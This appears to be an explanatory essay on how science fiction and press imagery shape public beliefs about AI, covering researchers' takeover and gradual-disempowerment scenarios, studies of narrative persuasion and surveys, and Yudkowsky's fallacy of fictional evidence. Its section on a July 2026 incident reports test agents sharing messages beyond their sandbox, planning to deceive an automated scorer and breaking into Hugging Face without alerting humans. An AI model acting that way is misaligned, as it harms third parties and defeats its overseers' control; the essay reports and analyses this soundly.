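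Japanese fiction suggests that the needs of a plot are only part of the explanation, because Japanese writers also need conflict but don't have to make the machine the enemy. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the report, uses the Terminator to represent Western stories and Doraemon, a robot cat, to represent Japanese ones, in which intelligent machines are more often friends or tools.

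Newer studies have tried to analyse films more systematically, and their results depend a good deal on which films they include. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a book by Nadine Hammele on how films portray AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb in 2020 returned 735 results. Hammele kept only Western feature films and excluded cyborgs, alien robots and other artificial beings. The Terminator calls itself a cyborg, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude it, although Skynet would still count.

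Stat Significant used a computer model to search more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries for AI characters and identify which were villains. OpenAI has quoted the resulting figure that AI appears in nearly 15% of this decade's films. Plot summaries are convenient but probably biased, because their writers are likely to mention a computer that kills the crew but omit one that simply flies the ship.

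Peiro (2025) combined computer analysis of text with close interpretation and found that films about AI are polarised in where and when they are set and in how they treat gender. The Royal Society report also describes the polarisation in gender, contrasting the Terminator's exaggerated muscles with the conventional beauty of Ava in *Ex Machina*. These studies can't show how strong the selection for spectacle is, because they cover only films that were made.

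### Terminator pictures in the press

News articles have shown the same images to people who may never watch the films. The Royal Society report calls the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British print and online outlets when they discuss AI safety. It attributes this to competition for attention and advertising, and to time pressure, which leads editors to use familiar stock pictures. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* describes such pictures, and the shiny white robots that illustrate more cheerful articles, as arguably the most visible misconception about AI.

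The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, has complained about this for years. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days of the institute's work on AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The picture is frightening, but it shows a danger that the institute doesn't believe in and makes its real argument easy to laugh at.

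The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical article as showing an evil-looking robot with a weapon and suggesting that robots will kill us because they have become conscious or evil. The institute says, with some amusement, that such articles summarise the scenario that AI researchers *don't* worry about.

Headlines can have the same effect as pictures. When the institute published an open letter in 2015 about building safety into AI, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and attacked CNET and the BBC for making it sound alarming. Articles may be calmer than their pictures, but a reader who sees only the picture and the headline will miss that. Kelley and colleagues, whose survey found that films were a common source of ideas about AI, cite an analysis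 of the *New York Times* in which coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

### What researchers describe instead

The institute itself describes a danger without hatred or robots. It worries that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals could harm people without malice, much as people who build a dam flood an ants' nest without hating the ants. It says such an AI would need only an internet connection, since it could make money, influence leaders and pay people to do physical work for it. This is still quite a dramatic picture, with one superior mind outwitting humanity.

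Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, departed further from the films in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual image of a malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong, and he described two other kinds of failure. In one, society uses AI to pursue what it can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, and gradually loses the ability to pursue what it really wants, such as safety or useful products. The measurements keep improving while people understand less and less of what is happening. In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence because doing so helps them perform well. They behave helpfully until a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster, when many fail at once and people can't regain control.

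Christiano wrote "What Failure Looks Like" before ChatGPT was released, so it is partly a historical document. It is still a useful contrast with the films because the first failure it describes has no villain and doesn't happen on a particular day. The second ends suddenly and could be adapted for film, though a screenwriter would have to cut the years of helpful behaviour that come first.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the slower possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner wants. These changes could reinforce one another. For example, companies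 that depend on AI could use their wealth to influence the law in ways that make it harder for people to object.

In 2002, Bostrom had already distinguished sudden extinctions, which he called "bangs", from "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value.

Kulveit and colleagues could be wrong. People might notice that they were losing influence and vote to stop it while they still could, and owners who kept control of their AI systems might share the benefits. Some researchers also expect a much faster takeover, and the scenario *AI 2027* includes one. But gradual disempowerment requires only that people keep accepting cheaper and better services, not that they lose a fight. Somebody watching for a robot war could therefore live through much of the process without recognising it.

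### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident partly resembles the films. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they did it.

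OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a system they shared. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

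Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

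The films were wrong to give the AI a body, since the whole attack took place in software, and wrong to make hatred its motive. METR used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. None of the categories was hostility to people. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

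There was no open war either. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans. The ending would not have satisfied an audience either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

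The films were right that machines might act together against their instructions. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, or tricking a person into helping. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

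The closest match in a well-known film is probably *Colossus*, in which two computers also join forces, though the filmmakers needed this for the plot. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, not to rule anybody. This was a serious case of misalignment but not an AI takeover, because the agents gained no lasting control.

METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential information from the report. They relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and they did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

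The incident doesn't fit the picture of gradual disempowerment very well either. It was fast and coordinated, and it had an obvious victim, so people who have learned to distrust dramatic scenarios should not assume that real events will always be dull. But the public is also more likely to hear about events like this one. A break-in has a date and a victim, and investigators can write a report about it. If a government slowly came to rely on AI for decisions its officials no longer understood, there might never be an incident to investigate.

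## What studies find about fiction and beliefs about AI

Films and novels favour dramatic futures, but this matters for public debate only if stories change what people believe about the world. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether they do, mostly with stories that aren't about machines. Research on AI in particular is newer and more limited, and it gives only weak support to the idea that Hollywood has made the public afraid of AI.

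### How a story can change a belief

Much of the research builds on the idea of transportation, which *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defined as absorption into a story. An absorbed reader pictures the scenes, responds emotionally to the characters and concentrates on what happens next. The theory is that people in this state are more likely to accept what the story implies about the real world.

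Green and Brock used a questionnaire to measure how absorbed readers were in a story. According to OnFiction (2014), eleven of its items were general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four asked about mental images from the specific story. Their best-known story is about a psychiatric patient who attacks someone in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, with 97 readers, those who scored higher on the questionnaire held more beliefs that matched the story and viewed its main characters more favorably. In the second, with 69 readers, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer passages that seemed false.

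These two results don't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already fear psychiatric patients might find such a story more gripping. A later experiment in the series addressed this by giving some readers instructions that made the story less absorbing, and those readers agreed with it less. Whether readers were told a story was fact or fiction generally made little difference, which suggests that knowing a science fiction story is invented may not protect people from its influence.

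A review by Green and Appel (2024) lists reduced resistance to persuasion among the effects of transportation, or absorption in a story. Someone caught up in a chase scene is unlikely to stop and question the film's claims. Realism may make a story more absorbing. In Green's (2004) study, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it.

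Stories can also teach people false information. Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues (2003) gave people stories containing correct and incorrect statements about the world, and the readers later used both kinds to answer a general-knowledge quiz. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) varied the setting of the story and found that readers still used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from everyday ones (both studies are described in Appel, Krause and colleagues, *Meaning Through Fiction*). People may find it easier to keep a claim separate from real knowledge when the story has an unrealistic setting, such as a spaceship.

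Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that a story's influence on beliefs can grow over time. They had 81 people read either a story with false claims about real-world topics or an unrelated story. The false claims persuaded readers immediately, and the effect was even larger in a group tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs right after reading, but their certainty had recovered by the later test. One possible explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember its source. In *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (2010), Appel and Richter argue that stories probably persuade differently from texts that present arguments, which would help explain why the ordinary defences against a bad argument don't always work on a story.

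These experiments mostly tested small claims, like the facts in a quiz, that readers had little reason to resist because few people have settled opinions about them. Many people do have a settled opinion on whether machines will take over the world, and they constantly hear about the subject from other sources, so a film may not change that belief as easily.

Stories may also have effects that critics don't expect, and a study that measures only the expected effect can miss them. *It's the end of the world and they know it* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories, which portray oppressive or ruined societies. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but the experiments found no sign that they reduced trust in politics, contrary to conventional wisdom.

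### Cultivation, and which way the influence runs

A laboratory experiment usually exposes people to one story, whereas most people have been watching films since childhood. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory to explain the effects of such long exposure to television. They argued that people who spend years with a medium's recurring images gradually come to see the real world in a similar way. Researchers distinguish effects on estimates, such as how common violent crime is, from effects on attitudes, such as whether strangers can be trusted. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) extends both ideas to AI with broad, humanlike abilities. It examines how exposure to news and entertainment about AI is associated with people's estimates of its development, and distinguishes a cognitive pathway from an emotional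 one.

Associations between exposure to science fiction and fear of AI are hard to interpret. Liang and Lee (2017) surveyed 1,541 American adults and found that fear of autonomous robots and AI, which about a quarter reported at a high level, was related to exposure to science fiction. The films may have frightened people, but people already uneasy about machines may also have chosen to watch films about dangerous ones, or an anxious temperament could explain both the fear and the choice of films.

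Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, such as age and education. Interviewing the same people twice is better because it shows whether the opinions of viewers and non-viewers diverge over time, although something other than films could still cause the divergence. Randomly assigning people to films would show the direction of influence, but researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with science fiction.

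### Films and "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision, call the weapons "killer robots". Opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran an experiment to test whether the public reacts as both sides assume, and described it on the website Good Authority.

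Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The study also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

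Neither the name nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the name made no difference to support for a ban, and concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". When people in the later study explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and military reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

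Young and Carpenter did find an effect among the most devoted viewers. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, and science fiction fans may differ from other people in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence of influence, because the researchers controlled the order. But it comes from a small part of the sample, so it is less certain than the finding that most people were unaffected.

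### People who think screen AI is realistic

Knowing how many films someone has seen tells us little about what they made of them. In their 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans, Nader and colleagues asked where people got their ideas about AI. They also compared people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't. They reported the differences as odds ratios, which readers can easily mistake for differences in how many people hold a belief, so the table gives percentages calculated from their counts. The rows on relationships and optimism leave out people who took neither side.

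| Belief | People who find screen AI realistic | People who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

The gap on AI taking over the world is only five percentage points. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Nader and colleagues report a much lower probability, 0.005, perhaps because their test also included people who were neutral about whether screen AI is realistic. The gap on emotional relationships is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements. People with that habit would tend to agree both that the films are realistic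 and that they could grow fond of a machine.

People who trusted the films were more hopeful about AI, and fewer of them expected it to take jobs or run surveillance. This doesn't fit well with the idea that fiction mainly spreads fear. They may have had friendlier films in mind, since the same respondents thought of helpful robots more often than killer ones. People who already expected AI to become humanlike may also have judged the films realistic for that reason.

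People who got information from entertainment were not significantly more or less likely to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that AI could replace jobs and run surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news, by a similar amount.

### The same people six months apart

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used the stronger method of surveying the same people twice. They questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

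They also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Far more gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% described AI as dangerous or out of control, and 9% described it as a source of progress. People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous.

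Science fiction viewing had no significant overall relationship with support for AI in March, or with how that support changed by the autumn. But people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on the scale. This fits the news coverage of the time, since 55% of a sample of 114 stories from major American outlets presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a danger.

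The results changed when Brewer and colleagues looked at combinations of habits. The next table shows the support for AI that their model predicts for the autumn.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about new technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
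| Talks about new technology nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news were unusually favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues were unusually hostile. Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news may have made menacing films look exaggerated, and that menacing films may be the ones people most enjoy discussing. Their explanation for the conversation pattern is more tentative because they had predicted the direction of the news pattern but not of this one. They also warn against making too much of these patterns, which together account for less than 1% of the variation in people's support for AI.

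An experiment from the same survey project, by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), gives the first explanation some support. The researchers showed people images of AI with a text that presented it as either progress or a danger. Support for AI was highest among those who saw harmless helper robots with the text about progress, and lowest among those who saw images such as Skynet, or the murderous robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films, with the text about danger. The effect of a frightening picture may therefore depend on the text beside it.

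### What one robot film did

Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a complete film, which is unusual in this research. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a comedy from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people after the film, and answered most of the questions again about two weeks later.

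Appel and colleagues conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology, but the film did not significantly change the students' willingness to buy or use a care robot. On a five-point scale, the two groups differed by 0.16 points just after the film and by 0.12 two weeks later, which could easily be chance. The film did give students a much clearer idea of what a care robot would do. The difference was a full point on a similar scale, and it lasted.

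The conclusion about acceptance rests on an indirect path. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their values, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports the first step, from the film to the clearer idea, but the other steps are correlations among the students. The researchers acknowledge that understanding a robot better might also have put some students off, which would explain why average willingness barely changed. With only 56 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on willingness.

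Transportation, or absorption in a story, did not explain the results. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and the pattern was the same however absorbed they were. At most, the experiment shows that a film can give people a lasting impression of a machine they have never encountered without changing how much they want it.

These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, while Brewer and colleagues asked about AI in general. "Science fiction" also covers different kinds of story. A regular viewer of *Star Trek*, with its likeable android Data, and a regular viewer of the *Terminator* films would give the same answer about how often they watch science fiction. If friendly and hostile machines push people's views in opposite directions, a survey that combines the two groups could find no effect even though both kinds of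 story had one.

### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys usually ask what people believe or support, and much less often what they can imagine. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked about the two separately. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They spoke to 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and to the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a STEM degree or working in IT, and 45 of the 60 said they didn't like science fiction.

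The interviewers first asked the students what they spontaneously associated with AI. They then asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

Students readily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing left to do, like the idle humans in the animated film *WALL-E*. About a third used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would understand. One student's entire first answer was "Like the Matrix!" Another described a civil war between humans and robots, with the survivors living in small communities, then said it probably came from a film whose title he didn't know.

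Students found good futures much harder to describe. Many hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous work, but their descriptions were short and general. One said that healthcare and education "would be much better" and that every country would be safer. The only positive film examples mentioned in all the interviews were a few from *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. The most common theme was an easier life, with machines doing the chores. More than half of the students said that the bad future had been easier to talk about. Some of those who found the good future easier said they wanted to stay optimistic, which doesn't necessarily mean that they found it easy to picture.

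Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. The students also imagined bigger changes in their bad futures, where machines overturned the whole social order a century or two from now. Their good futures looked much like the present with better appliances.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction before anyone asked about it. Only eight said that it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had also brought it up unprompted. This shows that people can use a film to think with while believing that it has not affected them. But mentioning *The Matrix* in an interview about robots doesn't prove that the film changed anyone's opinion, so the seven may have been right about themselves.

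Some students drew on science fiction they hadn't watched. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who never watched science fiction, had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes.

Few of the students expected the films to come true. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Nearly everyone else thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it, and several pointed out that films need conflict to attract an audience. The students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI.

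People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, an effect psychologists call availability. The Budapest students could easily call machine uprisings to mind but still said they were unlikely. They may have been correcting for the influence of films, or giving the interviewer the sensible answer. In either case, the imagination gap cannot be taken as a measure of fear.

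The sample was small and came from one city, and all the students were young and educated. Vicsek and Pinter say the results can't be generalised statistically, and that people of this age may have seen more dystopian stories than older people but be less afraid of AI. Hungarian popular culture draws heavily on Hollywood, so the same interviews might go differently in Japan, where robots are more often friends in stories.

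Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of positive stories, as did some students. But disasters may be easier to describe than good societies, whatever people have watched. Someone asked to imagine a terrible holiday and a perfect one would probably have more to say about the terrible one. Comparing AI with a technology that has featured in few films would help to separate these explanations, but the Budapest interviews covered only AI and robots.

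### Frightened audiences and critical ones

Researchers disagree about whether negative and clichéd portrayals have a strong, direct effect on what the public thinks. Vicsek and Pinter cite a 2025 systematic review by Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, among the works arguing that they do. The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger defended a different view in 2010, after studying how British people talked about biotechnology. She found that most people didn't treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen, and that a negative film didn't necessarily turn them against the technology. In earlier focus groups, Hughes and Kitzinger had found that people used fiction mostly to illustrate a point, not as a source of facts.

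Most of the evidence on AI fits Kitzinger's view better. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, regular viewers of science fiction were no more opposed to AI than other people, though they should have been if films frightened audiences directly. A reminder of killer-robot films raised opposition to autonomous weapons only among the keenest fans, whereas a direct effect should have appeared across the whole sample. The Budapest students could explain why films exaggerate.

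People who view fiction critically may still be influenced by it. The early experiments on transportation suggest that people can absorb a claim from a story they know is invented, and people in interviews mostly report the influences they have noticed. One Budapest student thought immediately of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*. She decided on reflection that the future wouldn't be like that, but the picture she was judging still came from the films. Someone who answers a pollster in ten seconds may not stop to reflect.

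Vicsek and Pinter therefore think the dispute overlooks that a person can reject every frightening film and still have no clear idea of a good future. They worry that this makes it harder for the public to debate what it wants from AI. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that people who can describe a good future in detail vote differently or make better decisions about technology.

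### How large the effect is

The results from Brewer and colleagues give a rough idea of how large an average effect could be. Watching science fiction nearly every day, rather than rarely, was associated with a rise in support for AI of only about 0.06 points on the 0-to-4 scale. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.25. This is consistent with a small influence in either direction over those six months, but not with a large one.

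Plain argument can apparently change people's views of AI more than fiction does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how reading about AI affected 815 Americans' opinions of it. Of these participants, 97 read extracts from three non-fiction articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Their views on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI shifted substantially in a single sitting. The other 718 read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, using words such as "think" and "decide". This wording had little or no effect.

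The experiment by Hou and colleagues shows that opinions about AI can change quickly, so the weak results for films are probably not due to people having fixed views. But the experiment tested articles written to persuade, not fiction, and most films about AI are not meant to persuade. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the reading, so the changes may not have lasted.

Almost all of these studies could miss the influence of science fiction that people encounter secondhand. Surveys compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, but the student who had never seen *The Terminator* would count as unexposed to it. If a few famous images have reached nearly everyone through jokes, news pictures and conversation, heavy and light viewers could have similar beliefs even though stories had shaped both. This influence is also hard to prove, because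 very few people who have never encountered these images are left to serve as a comparison.

People who have used AI can reason from that experience as well as from fiction. In the first set of Budapest interviews, many students had encountered nothing more advanced than assistants such as Siri, which several did not consider real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. By 2024, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions, and were more likely to say that they no longer relied on films. Students in the first set had often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. This assumption had largely disappeared by the second set.

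Using AI affected students differently. Some thought it had exposed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. The two sets of interviews involved different people and were separated by two and a half years of news about AI, so personal use alone can't explain the change. Personal use also didn't close the imagination gap. Students who had used AI drew on that experience to describe a good future, but what they imagined was often modest. One student interviewed in 2024, asked to imagine the best that robots and AI could bring, pictured them washing the dishes, cooking and cleaning.

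## Treating a story as evidence

To generalise from fictional evidence is to draw conclusions about the world from events an author invented, as if someone had observed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who thinks that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, named this mistake in a 2003 talk. He set out the argument in an October 2007 essay, published on the website Read the Sequences as *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He was already tired of this response in 2007, and one of the students in Budapest gave a version of it, beginning with "Like the Matrix!"

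### Yudkowsky's argument

People who bring up *The Matrix* in a conversation about advanced AI don't believe that it is true. Their defence is that science fiction writers have already tried to picture the future, so we should use their thinking. Yudkowsky takes this defence seriously, but replies that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, and cites Bostrom's good-story bias.

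Yudkowsky thinks that trying to correct for that bias would not be enough, because stories don't include probabilities. In his parody, a hero who boards an alien ship is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to pick one weapon instead of weighing the possibilities as a forecaster must. Readers see only the choice, so they can't tell whether the author was nearly certain of it or just liked the sound of it.

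A short title then makes these choices look like a single idea. In *The Matrix*, machines become able to defeat humanity, fight a war with it, keep people alive afterwards, draw energy from human bodies, and simulate a world well enough to fool almost everyone. Any of these could be false while the others were true. Someone who asks whether the future will be "like *The Matrix*" is asking about all of them at once.

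Yudkowsky also argues that opening with the film determines which questions people ask next. They picture robot armies and a long struggle between two sides, so they discuss who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind someone could build, how much depends on the way the first ones are built, or whether anyone can predict a system smarter than themselves. Rejecting the film doesn't help much, because the discussion is still about the film. Yudkowsky compares journalists who ask whether the future will be like *2001* or *A.I.* to someone who asks whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, because both questions leave out every other option.

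Yudkowsky thinks people can treat a film as a case from history, which might or might not repeat itself, without mistaking it for a prophecy. In the *Terminator* films the nuclear war starts on 29 August 1997, and fans did not spend that day in fallout shelters. But when someone suggests building a very intelligent AI, people ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To Yudkowsky, they sound like someone recalling the fall of a small Italian state in the fourteenth century.

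Yudkowsky admits to making this mistake himself. In a discussion about connecting brains to computers, someone argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect much from the technology. Their evidence was that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He could reasonably have said that Vinge might have written Blumenthal that way for reasons unrelated to forecasting. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that knowing about the error doesn't do much to prevent it.

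Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect is that borrowed images replace people's own thinking. His example is the Borg, the cold, part-machine people in *Star Trek*. He says that when journalists hear about brain-computer interfaces, they wonder whether the future will contain Borg. They could instead ask how anyone knows that such a device would make people less kind. He offers no data showing that this happens, though some of the Budapest students did describe the future with scenes from films they considered unrealistic.

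### One hundred bits

The essay's most technical argument is about how people come to consider a possibility at all. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence is an observation that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so each bit doubles the claim's odds. A 100-bit claim starts at odds of 2 to the power of −100, about the odds of correctly guessing 100 coin tosses in a row.

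| Bits of evidence so far | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | About 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 103 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 108 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The first 98 bits of evidence only make the claim worth arguing about, and five more make it probable. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to pick this possibility out from all the others. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules has skipped that step, because the idea came from a film and not from evidence.

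Yudkowsky's figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the assumptions in *The Matrix*. The argument is also much weaker against broad claims than against detailed ones. An AI takeover could happen through blackmail, gradual dependence or many other routes, so the claim that one will happen needs far less evidence than the claim about capsules. If the broader claim started at a probability of one in a thousand, about ten bits of evidence would bring it to even odds.

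### Why details persuade

Adding details to a prediction can make it feel more likely, but it can't raise the probability, because the chance that two things both happen is never greater than the chance of either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman found that people often break this rule, and they named the error the conjunction fallacy.

In their best-known experiment, they described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Training in statistics helped. Only 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics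 courses made the error. Knowing the subject didn't help much. Doctors who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the same error 91% of the time.

Another experiment is closer to how people judge a plot. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students made a similar mistake about disasters. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

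Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging a scenario by how well its parts fitted together, a habit that "generally favors outcomes that make good stories". Screenwriters are skilled at making the parts fit. If a film shows why a defence computer would attack its makers, the attack may seem more likely than it would if predicted without a reason, even though that prediction would also cover attacks made for other reasons or for none that anyone understands.

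The forecasters' error has a more charitable explanation. Each of them saw only one version of the question, and reading about the invasion may have reminded some of a cause that the other group had overlooked. If so, the estimate of 0.14% was too low and the detailed scenario was useful, though the two averages still can't both be right. Tversky and Kahneman said that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that relying on them to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading.

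Later research has confirmed the fallacy but shown that it depends on the question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 people and found the effect again, but not for a second character, James. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, had adults think aloud, which reduced their errors about people like Linda but not in a game of chance. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people did much better when asked to count cases, such as how many men out of 100 had had a heart attack. They had written their questions to provoke errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people go wrong in ordinary life.

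### Seven details at 80%

In *Burdensome Details*, another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recommends separating a scenario into its details and asking of each one, "How do we know this detail?" Evidence for one part does not support the rest, even when an author presents them as one story.

The plot of *The Terminator* could be divided into seven claims:

1. The armed forces build an AI to run their defences.
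2. They give it control of nuclear weapons.
3. It starts to pursue aims of its own.
4. People notice and try to switch it off.
5. It responds by attacking them.
6. It uses the nuclear weapons to do so.
7. Some people survive and fight the machines.

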